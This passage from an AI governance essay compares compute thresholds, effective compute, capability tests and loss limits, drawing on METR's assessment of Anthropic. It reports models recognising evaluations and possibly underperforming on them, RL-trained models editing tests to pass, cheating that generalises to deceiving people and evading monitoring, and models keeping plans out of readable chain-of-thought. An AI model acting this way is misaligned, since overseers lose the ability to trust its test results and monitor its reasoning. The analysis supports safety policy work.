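Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in one run, even if it put no limit on its internal research. This is a bolder claim than the disclosure. If a rival with equally good algorithms quadruples its training compute every year, it will be using 16 times as much after two years. To make up for that, the developer would need algorithms about a year and a half ahead if they improve sixfold a year, or about eight months ahead if AI agents raised that to sixtyfold. His forecast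 depends on that kind of acceleration, or on extra compute adding much less than it used to.

The word "most" also allows for exceptions. Vladimir_Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. A threshold at that level might still catch the models that matter most, at least for now.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 FLOPs threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. In that incident, in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic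 more than most of its competitors because he believes it trains more efficiently, though he concedes that he can't see their figures.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects to the lower threshold. He warned in October that Anthropic's draft bill, which classes models above 10^25 operations as frontier systems, would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The cost of compute supports his warning, since a startup can afford a $7 million training run, and Heim and Koessler cite evidence that the computation a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years. But a bill can exempt small companies directly, as SB 53 does by reserving some duties for those with revenue above $500 million. The more serious problem is that, with algorithms improving sixfold a year, a threshold ten times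 lower makes up for only about 15 months of progress.

### Effective compute

Companies had foreseen this problem and tried to solve it with effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra operations. To calculate it, a developer estimates how much compute an older method would have needed to reach the new model's loss.

Suppose a company's old method gives these results, which are invented:

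| Operations with the old method | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1 × 10^25 | 0.76 |
| 2 × 10^25 | 0.75 |
| 4 × 10^25 | 0.74 |

The company then uses an improved method to train a model with 2 × 10^25 operations, and the model reaches a loss of 0.74. Its effective compute is 4 × 10^25 operations. Compared with a predecessor trained with 10^25 operations, the new model used twice the actual compute and has four times the effective compute.

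The first frontier safety frameworks used such multiples to decide when to repeat tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for new tests after every doubling of effective compute, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 after every fourfold increase. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for every sixfold increase. If actual compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows 24-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would test about every two and a half months, Anthropic every five and Google DeepMind every seven.

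Anthropic's policy gave loss as an example of how to track effective compute. Measured that way, effective compute is loss in different units, so it has the same weaknesses. A rule based on loss alone would not have required new tests for o1, because its pretraining loss was almost the same as GPT-4o's. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had allowed for this by also planning tests every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning.

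The conversion also magnifies errors. In the invented table, a 0.01 difference in loss doubles the effective compute, so a slightly easier test text could trigger a full round of tests under OpenAI's rule, and a slightly harder one could postpone it. Developers who estimate efficiency from small trial runs face the problem Davidson describes. If a new method looks 1.1 times as efficient in trials but proves four times as efficient in the full run, they will underestimate the model's effective compute by a factor of 3.6, nearly a whole step under Anthropic's rule.

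Heim and Koessler judged effective compute a better proxy for risk than actual compute, but much harder to measure. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) cites another form of effective compute in an early draft of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The draft would have covered any model likely to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The legislature removed the clause, and the final bill combined the fixed compute threshold with a cost threshold of $100 million.

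Companies gradually gave up the multiples too. In October 2024, Anthropic kept its factor of four but added six months of accumulated post-training improvements as an alternative trigger for testing. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped its doubling rule and applied its policy to every new frontier model it planned to release. Google DeepMind promised regular testing without a multiple in its 2025 revision. These rules are easier to follow because companies don't have to work out what an old method would have achieved.

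### Ways under the line

A developer can stay below a compute threshold without giving up capability, mostly through ordinary engineering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists inference-time reasoning, distillation and cheap fine-tuning as ways a model's risk can grow faster than its operation count.

The crudest way to avoid a compute threshold is to split a training run in two. A company could train a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, rename it and train it for another 9 × 10^24. The EU counts compute cumulatively, so it would add the two together if one company did both. This works less well when several companies modify a model in turn. Three firms could each add training worth 30% of the original model's compute, nearly doubling the total, without any of them meeting the one-third criterion. That criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could still intervene if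 it noticed.

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing a model in this or similar ways can save up to about 90% of the training compute. A student trained with 4 × 10^24 operations might therefore match a model that would have taken 4 × 10^25 from scratch. They estimate that enlarging a trained model and continuing to train it saves 20% to 76%. They recommend that regulators account for such savings when calculating a reused model's total compute.

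Synthetic data moves compute out of the training run. If a company uses 6 × 10^24 operations to have an existing model write and check solutions to mathematical problems, and then 8 × 10^24 to train a new model on them, the training run stays below 10^25. The EU would count both, for a total of 1.4 × 10^25. But companies often use the same synthetic text for several models, so the law would need a rule for dividing the compute that generated it among those models.

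Inference compute, which is used to run the finished model, is the hardest to include. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests as a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in inference compute improves performance about as much as a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in pretraining compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform roughly like one trained with 10^27 (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). Ord notes that many methods stop improving long before this point, and that the gains are largest on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Hacking often has checkable answers too, since an intruder can tell whether a break-in has worked.

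If a threshold included inference compute, whether a model crossed it would depend on how people used the model. The same model could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another who paid for more computing time. Ord considers a second, lower threshold, perhaps at 10^24, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. Since all the leading companies now train their models this way, the lower threshold would in practice become the main one.

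In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) had warned of the same shift while several governments were still writing laws on the assumption that more advanced AI would come from larger pretraining runs.

### Checking the count

Compute is still easier to verify than loss or capability, because it requires physical equipment. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues for governing compute partly because it is detectable and quantifiable, and because the chip supply chain has few companies. Sales records show roughly how many advanced chips a company owns, and cloud companies keep records of who rented how many and for how long. A company with 1,000 chips can't have done a training run that needed 30,000 chips for three months.

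Such records set an upper limit on what a developer could have trained, but don't show what its chips were doing. In a 2023 paper, Yonadav Shavit, one of the OpenAI employees who later answered criticism of Pachocki's proposal, described a way to find out. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the parameters they were working on, and the developer would keep a record of its training runs. Inspectors would pick some chips, retrieve the saved copies and check them against the record by repeating short stretches of training. Governments would also have to track who owned the chips, because otherwise a developer could train on ones that nobody inspected.

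In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a log of everything a company's chips do. Each entry would list the type of work, the user, the kind of chip, the hours used, and the model and data involved. Splitting a run would achieve little, because both halves would appear in the same log. They warn that the basic version wouldn't withstand a company determined to cheat, but think additional measures could limit the error to about 6%.

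That would be excellent for a single training run. But if it means 6% of everything a large company computes, that 6% is enough to train whole models. Half a million chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, perform about 6 × 10^27 operations in a year. Six per cent of that is almost 4 × 10^26, enough for nearly four training runs at California's threshold or nearly forty at the EU's.

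Outsiders currently have to guess at training compute. AI companies keep it secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish accepts that Anthropic's disclosure has a drawback, according to IT之家. Vladimir_Nesov had estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations in pretraining. After the disclosure, Nesov's revised guess was 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or about 7 × 10^25 operations by the formula. The first estimate would have put the models well above the SB 53 threshold, while the second puts their pretraining below it. Anthropic has begun to publish how it divides its compute between uses. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also describes the company's plan to let embedded evaluators monitor such figures.

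Better algorithms also make compliance harder to check, because smaller runs need fewer chips. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 32,000 chips for 90 days, and a cluster that size is difficult to hide. Over the same period, a run of 10^25 takes 3,200 chips and one of 2.8 × 10^24 takes 900, which an ordinary cloud customer might rent. backslashN therefore calls the disclosure really bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on verifying compute. One of them, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to exploit them.

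Vladimir_Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and the methods developed since are three times as efficient, reproducing it would still take 10^26 operations, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more. Runs of that size are still visible. But if efficiency improves sixfold each year, then within another year and a half, reproducing Fable 5 would take fewer than 3,000 chips running for 90 days.

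## Capability tests as triggers

Testers can try to find out directly whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, which a regulator can't learn from the number of operations used to train it. The leading AI companies rely on such tests in their frontier safety frameworks, which are their policies for linking dangerous abilities to safeguards. In practice, the companies have rarely judged whether a model has these abilities by test scores alone.

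### What the frameworks require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework contain similar thresholds for biological and chemical weapons.

| Framework | Threshold | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as its present ones |
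| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High": the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Have safeguards in place before release |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Critical Capability Level": the model helps people with low or moderate resources enough to add severe harm | Secure the model and make a safety case before release |

Anthropic and OpenAI also have higher thresholds. Anthropic's next one is for a model that could replace the few hundred specialists who know how to develop new weapons as deadly as COVID-19. At its "Critical" level, OpenAI must have safeguards during development as well as before release.

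Crossing a threshold commits Anthropic to less than it used to. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under the original 2023 policy, the company promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In February 2026 it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it no longer commits to following those recommendations on its own. It reasons that if a careful developer stops, less careful ones may set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay a model that can automate AI research if it is clearly ahead of its competitors, or if all those with comparable models have contained the risk and it has not. Otherwise, crossing a threshold now triggers safeguards and reports but doesn't require a pause.

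*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online review, finds a different gap in OpenAI's policy. The sections on safeguards don't specify how sure the company has to be that the safeguards work, so the review concludes that the policy "isn't much of a commitment".

The EU uses the same method in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define tiers for each systemic risk by what a model can do, test the model, and decide whether the risk is acceptable before going ahead. In the EU, then, compute mostly determines which models fall under the strictest rules, and capability tests help determine what their developers must do. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to show how its practices fit the code and California's law, but the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

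### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic first activated its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May 2025. The main threat was that someone with a basic technical background might use the model to make or obtain a biological weapon. Nobody can test that directly, so testers measure how much a model helps with part of the work. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one common design. Novices attempt a simulation of the important steps, some with the model and some without, and testers compare the two groups' success rates.

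Anthropic described its own trial in the model's system card, the safety report published with it. Groups of eight to ten people without weapons expertise had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Graders gave the internet-only plans an average score of 25% and the plans written with Opus 4 an average of 63%, about 2.5 times as high.

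Anthropic estimated that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio of 2.5 was below both figures, but Anthropic decided it was too close to rule out the danger. The trial was also too small to show whether the true ratio was below either figure, because each average had a margin of 13 points. The extremes of those margins allow any ratio from 1.3 (50% against 38%) to 6.3 (76% against 12%).

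Anthropic said it had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. But its policy required it to show that a model was far enough below the threshold, and it could no longer do so as it had for earlier models. It therefore added classifiers, which are separate models that block attempts to get extended help with weapons. It also added more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the computers that store the model. Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, had a ratio of 1.7 and stayed under the lower standard.

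Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who steals the model. Anthropic argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of getting round the safeguards) than through theft. That argument is fair for this threat, but a company that can rewrite a duty a week before it applies is under much less pressure than one facing a law.

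### A judgment instead of a score

OpenAI made a similar decision about hacking in August 2026. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), internal tests over a few days had found significant advances in Astra, a then-unreleased model. Based on these results and expert assessments, the company concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capability. A model at this level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

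OpenAI announced its finding before release, the morning after reaching it, whereas Anthropic announced its safeguards for Opus 4 on release day. OpenAI's finding also concerned a more severe threshold, which requires safeguards during development. The finding did not prevent OpenAI from later releasing models in the Astra line.

In both cases people decided by weighing the evidence, without waiting for a score to reach a fixed value. Anthropic had stopped using prespecified tests as triggers in October 2024. It reasoned that they might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. In its current policy, it accepts that it can't say beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

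The effect of an uncertain test result therefore depends largely on the burden of proof. Doubt about whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold was enough to activate the safeguards. Under the current policy, however, the threshold for automated AI research counts as crossed only if Anthropic determines that it has been, so the same amount of doubt could lead to no change.

### What tests miss

The main advantage of capability tests is that they measure the dangerous ability directly, after all the training that contributes to it. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, but a test of long problems would easily distinguish them. Testers can also give a model tools and time to reason, as an attacker would. And it is easier to explain to the public why a model needs safeguards if it helps novices make weapons than if it has a loss of 0.70.

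Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, and many of their plans depend on capability tests. But in 2025 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, argued that these tests were not on track to play the role people expected.

A capability test can show that a model lacks an ability only while the model still fails it. If a model fails 20 attempts out of 20, testers can be 95% confident that its success rate on such tasks is below 14%. If it passes all 20, the results don't show how much more it could do. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that its most concrete tests of AI research ability had begun to "saturate" (Benzinga, 2026). It still believed that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research, but with less confidence.

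Once the tests saturate, companies turn to softer evidence, such as users' own estimates. A LessWrong post by wunan cites an Anthropic system card in which all the AI research tests were close to saturation, and the median estimate among heavy users of the model was that it made them about twice as productive. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but thought the tools had made them about 20% faster.

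METR (2026) found that the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions. METR also judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Evidence this weak would activate the safeguards under the rule Anthropic applied to Opus 4, but it would delay them under a rule that requires the company to determine that a model has crossed the threshold.

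Testers can also underestimate a model by giving it weak prompts and tools or too little compute. Apollo Research forecast that at the beginning of 2026, AI agents would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, with basic prompts and tools, and 87% with carefully optimised ones. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford's loose estimate that AI companies use their models with about 10,000 times as much compute as the public does. A test on an ordinary compute budget could therefore greatly understate what a company's own agents can do.

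Contamination causes the opposite error, inflating a model's score. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified after finding that every leading model it tested could reproduce official solutions or details of the problem text for some tasks. If a test of dangerous capabilities were contaminated, a false alarm would be a nuisance for the developer. The damage would last longer, because testers couldn't tell whether the next high score reflected skill or memory, and writing a new test of dangerous biology takes expensive specialists.

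The results also come late, partly because trials with human participants take time to organise. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses if a much riskier model appears between reports. Each report covers the models Anthropic had on a date up to 30 days before publication. For the August 2026 report, that date was 15 July. METR's review of the report's section on automated research came out on 5 November, nearly four months after that date.

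Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave differently. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell if each of 1,000 transcripts came from a test or from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would correctly pick out the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Later that year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. It could have recognised tests more often than that, since a model can notice a test without saying so.

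A model might do badly on a capability test on purpose. Showing that a model recognises tests doesn't prove that it does this, and a model that always does its best will give accurate results even if it knows it is being tested. But such recognition weakens any argument that a model is safe because it failed a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

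### A capability index as the trigger

An index such as the ECI is less prone to saturation than any single test, because its makers can add harder benchmarks as models master the old ones. Mowshowitz complained on 30 November that Anthropic preferred capability tests to loss but had not named a concrete alternative. Four days later, Kaplan argued that a company can lower its index score only by making its product worse or lying.

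This argument works well for models on sale, because outsiders can run the benchmarks themselves. It is weaker for models that a company keeps for its own research, because outsiders can't test them and there are no customers to disappoint. Yet these internal models matter most for Kaplan's stated aim, which is to prevent AI systems from building better AI systems without human oversight, a specific form of recursive self-improvement.

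Another problem is that the ECI's scale is arbitrary, so a limit of 190 wouldn't correspond to any particular danger. Regulators could give the scale some meaning by using the score of the first model for which a company couldn't rule out serious help with biological weapons. They could then presume that any model with a higher score needs the same safeguards until tests show otherwise. This would work like the EU's presumption about compute, but the ECI is a closer proxy for ability. The approach wouldn't help regulators choose a limit for dangers that no model has posed yet.

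Small statistical choices can also change the scores. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) gives an example. The ECI's formula allows the expected benchmark score to approach 100% but never reach it, so a perfect result would imply infinite capability unless the statistician replaces it with a slightly lower one. On ARC-AGI alone, a perfect result implies a capability of about 167 if it is counted as 99%, and about 178 if it is counted as 99.9%. Results on other benchmarks reduce this difference, but by less as models reach 100% on more of them.

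A company that runs its own index chooses what goes into it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises more for its internal benchmarks. This would inflate its scores relative to Epoch AI's, even if the company reported them honestly.

Anthropic already uses aggregate capability as a trigger, although it looks at the rate of improvement instead of the level. Its policy's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It is also met if capability is improving at double the rate expected without much help from AI, and automation is plausibly a substantial reason. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold.

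A ratio of two rates avoids arbitrary units, because stretching the scale multiplies both rates by the same factor. But someone has to choose the baseline, and saturated benchmarks can hide part of the recent improvement. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July 2026, when it specified that AI assistance doesn't count if it only offsets a slowdown elsewhere. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

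### METR inside Anthropic

Outsiders can't measure this rate properly, because they don't see a company's unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump in capability and no lasting acceleration. Embedded evaluators could see the unreleased models, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants legislation to put such evaluators inside the leading companies.

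METR has come closest to doing this job. It had already read an unredacted Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). METR then had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use.

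METR's estimate fell almost exactly on Anthropic's threshold. It found that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. Another is that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, which is the opposite of the suspicion about inflated scores.

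Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Whether a rule set at exactly 2.0 took effect would have depended on which analysis the company picked. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Under the standard Anthropic applied to Opus 4, that plausibility would probably have been enough. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, went further and wrote that "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have begun.

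The visit also revealed that Anthropic's public risk report differed from the version it gave its reviewers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, but it added that exceeding two seemed plausible. The wording mattered because the threshold was two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

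METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of what might slow research down. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment, as METR acknowledges. Mowshowitz backs a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would at least let lawmakers see the full evidence.

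Besides controlling the redactions, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety midway through the visit. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR also lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models. METR took no payment apart from free use of Claude, but it acknowledges that criticising redactions could lead companies to refuse it access in future. Evaluators with a legal right of entry would not face this risk.

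Two weeks after METR published its findings, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. For a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, Anthropic plans to carry out ambitious security projects and keep complete logs of critical development work, and it must get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report. Meanwhile, it can keep training more capable models unless one of the two competitive situations applies.

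## What a loss limit would do to AI development

A binding loss limit would stop a company from building a base model with a lower loss, but the company would still have researchers, chips and customers, so it would look for other ways to make progress. It could apply more reinforcement learning (RL) to its existing base models, use its finished models for research, or develop better training methods for when the limit is relaxed. Whether the limit makes AI safer depends partly on how dangerous these alternatives are.

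### Where the effort would go

Kaplan expects companies under a cap to combine smaller, cheaper base models with very intensive RL, according to 机器之心. Better training methods would make this easier. If methods become six times as efficient in a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a company could reach the same loss with about 41% as many parameters and 41% as much text (0.41 × 0.41 ≈ 1/6). Much of the cost of RL comes from having the model generate attempts, and the smaller model would generate about 2.4 times as many for the same money.

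Post-training might make the cap ineffective. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher. Such a system could then most likely build smarter successors despite the cap.

In September 2026 that point still seemed some way off. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days to see whether it would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. One task was a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model concludes that it was far from able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers. But when METR later visited Anthropic, it found that the company was already improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. A loss limit would still let the company use the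 models responsible for that speedup.

### Is more RL on a weaker base model riskier?

RL rewards outputs that score well, even if the model got the score in a way its developer never intended. For example, a coding task might reward a program for passing tests that the model can edit. If the model edits the tests so that its program passes, it gets the reward, and training makes it more likely to edit tests again.

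凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of RL environments (tasks with rules for scoring them) and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The damage can spread beyond the flawed task. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) describes Anthropic research from November 2025 in which models learned to cheat on programming tasks and then began to deceive people and evade monitoring, including in situations the training had not covered.

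A weaker base model could be more vulnerable to this. Suppose two models each pass by editing the tests in 2% of their attempts. The stronger one also solves the problem honestly in 80% of attempts, and the weaker one in 10%. Cheating then accounts for about 2% of the stronger model's rewards (2 out of 82) but 17% of the weaker model's (2 out of 12), so training reinforces cheating much more in the weaker model. The stronger model might be better at finding flaws in the scoring, though, which would reduce or reverse the difference.

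Kaplan's evidence comes from four Claude models that went through post-training in the same batch. An automated audit then scored them for misaligned behaviour, with lower scores being better. 机器之心 gives the results:

| Model, from weakest to strongest base | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan's explanation is that pretraining has a simple objective and a more capable base model generalises better from alignment training. A weak model might learn only to refuse the particular requests it saw in training, while a stronger one might learn the reason for refusing them.

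If the strength of the base model made no difference, four models would fall into this order about once in 24 times. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary and adds that Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested. Its low score may reflect better behaviour under observation. Without it, the other three scores still fall as the base models get stronger, but three models could easily fall into that order by chance.

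The comparison also doesn't quite match the effect of a loss limit. Anthropic kept post-training similar and varied the base model, whereas a limit would restrict the base model and lead companies to do more post-training. The scores suggest that a better base model helps, but they don't show how much harm additional RL does. Anthropic could test this by continuing RL on the Opus 5.5 base model until it matched Fable 5.2's capability, then auditing both models. Comparing them at equal capability would also be fairer because a weak model may do less damage even if it misbehaves slightly more often.

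### Reasoning that a monitor can't read

OpenAI, by contrast, is concerned that lower loss could make chain-of-thought monitoring less effective. Monitoring works best when a model can't do difficult things without writing them down, and 机器之心 reports OpenAI's finding that models can complete more tasks without a chain of thought as loss falls.

If a plan to sabotage a piece of software requires 12 steps of reasoning, a model that can manage only four steps at a time without writing has to record some intermediate results, which a monitor might notice. A model that can manage all 12 without writing could discuss only the ordinary programming task in its chain of thought, and the monitor would find nothing suspicious there.

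The text that a model does write can also become less useful. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought had become somewhat harder to read. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought when told to. This skill is harmless when a user asks for reasoning in a certain style, but it could help a model keep a plan out of its written reasoning. Pachocki expects the main methods of auditing alignment to degrade further.

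Kaplan accepts these findings but replies that monitors can improve along with the models they watch, because developers can build both from the same better base models. Overall, he thinks capping pretraining while leaving RL unrestricted is riskier.

His reply is strongest where the evidence is visible but hard to interpret. A better monitor could detect a subtle flaw in a program, or detect that an agent has opened files its task doesn't require. But a monitor has no access to reasoning that the model never wrote, so it would have to rely on the model's actions alone, and the damage may have begun by the time an action looks suspicious. A monitor built from the same base model as the model it monitors might also share its faults. Developers could use an older model they trust more, but that monitor would fall behind as new models improved.

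A loss limit wouldn't necessarily keep reasoning readable. Companies under a limit would do more RL that rewards only correct answers, which gives a model no reason to write in a way people can follow. The argument for the limit is that a weaker base model has to write down more of its reasoning, but heavier RL could make that reasoning less honest or harder to read. Nobody has published a comparison of the two effects at the same level of capability.

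The disagreement also affects how far one can trust Kaplan's misalignment scores. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of tests as they improve, and Fable 5.2, the strongest of the four, was the most aware. If that is a general trend, behavioural audits will become less reliable for the models that appear best aligned.

### Progress that builds up behind the limit

Zach Stein-Perlman raises a more basic objection in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. He thinks limiting AI research itself is crucial, because a company barred from training a better model can still discover how to train one. The company would keep collecting improvements, and he expects the slowdown would probably end suddenly if China stole them.

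A loss limit would do little to prevent such research. A company could try a new method on small models, whose losses are well above the limit, and measure how much compute it saves. It could also train a full-sized model to just above the limit with a tenth of the usual compute. Both experiments would comply with the rule and show the company how to go well past the limit. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki himself thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

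Larsen and colleagues call this accumulated but unused progress an overhang. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that the loss of OpenAI's recent models has fallen by about 0.156 a year. If a limit of 0.70 lasted six months and methods kept improving at that pace, the first model trained afterwards could have a loss of about 0.62. That drop of 0.08 is about half the difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and it would come in a single step.

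The real jump would probably be smaller, because some methods work differently at full scale and companies couldn't test them properly while the limit was in force. Methods might also improve more slowly with fewer new models to help with research. But companies might move people from product development to research while they waited.

A limit can be useful even if it creates an overhang. Larsen and colleagues argue that it does net harm only if the harm from faster progress afterwards outweighs the value of the time gained. Six extra months could be very valuable if researchers used them to develop a reliable monitor. Regulators could also relax the limit gradually. If they lowered the permitted loss by 0.02 a month, the drop from 0.70 to 0.62 would take four months, leaving time to examine a model at each step. Gradual relaxation wouldn't help if a company abandoned the rule or someone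 stole the methods.

Larsen and colleagues therefore still favour the proposal, even a simple version that bans, for at least a few months, training models with a lower loss. They see its failure to cover post-training as a reason to add rules rather than reject it. They admit that a loss limit could distract from better policies, but think the benefit of having a real standard most likely outweighs this. They would support it much more strongly if it also restricted research into pretraining methods. Davidmanheim is less willing to start with a partial measure, and would stop all training until developers had agreed on rules.

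### Compute caps and deployment lags

Stein-Perlman's preferred alternative is a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research. The cap covers everything a company does to make its models more capable, including experiments, data generation and the AI agents that help with them. The legal thresholds, by contrast, count the operations used to train one model.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the idea with a company that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% for serving customers. Under a cap, capabilities research might fall to 19% and serving customers might rise to 51%, with the rest going mainly to safety work and misuse monitoring. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. They don't think a year would be enough to make AI safe, and would use it to put a more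 durable policy in place.

The company would publish its compute shares, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them against its logs. Deciding what counts as capabilities research is the hard part, because some work, such as a tool that finds errors in training data, might make a model both safer and more capable. Dean and Larsen would count such work towards the cap and have the company describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects it had classified as something else.

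A compute cap slows research from the day it begins, but its effect could fade. If AI agents doubled what researchers learned from each hour of computing, 15% of a company's compute would produce as much research as 30% did before.

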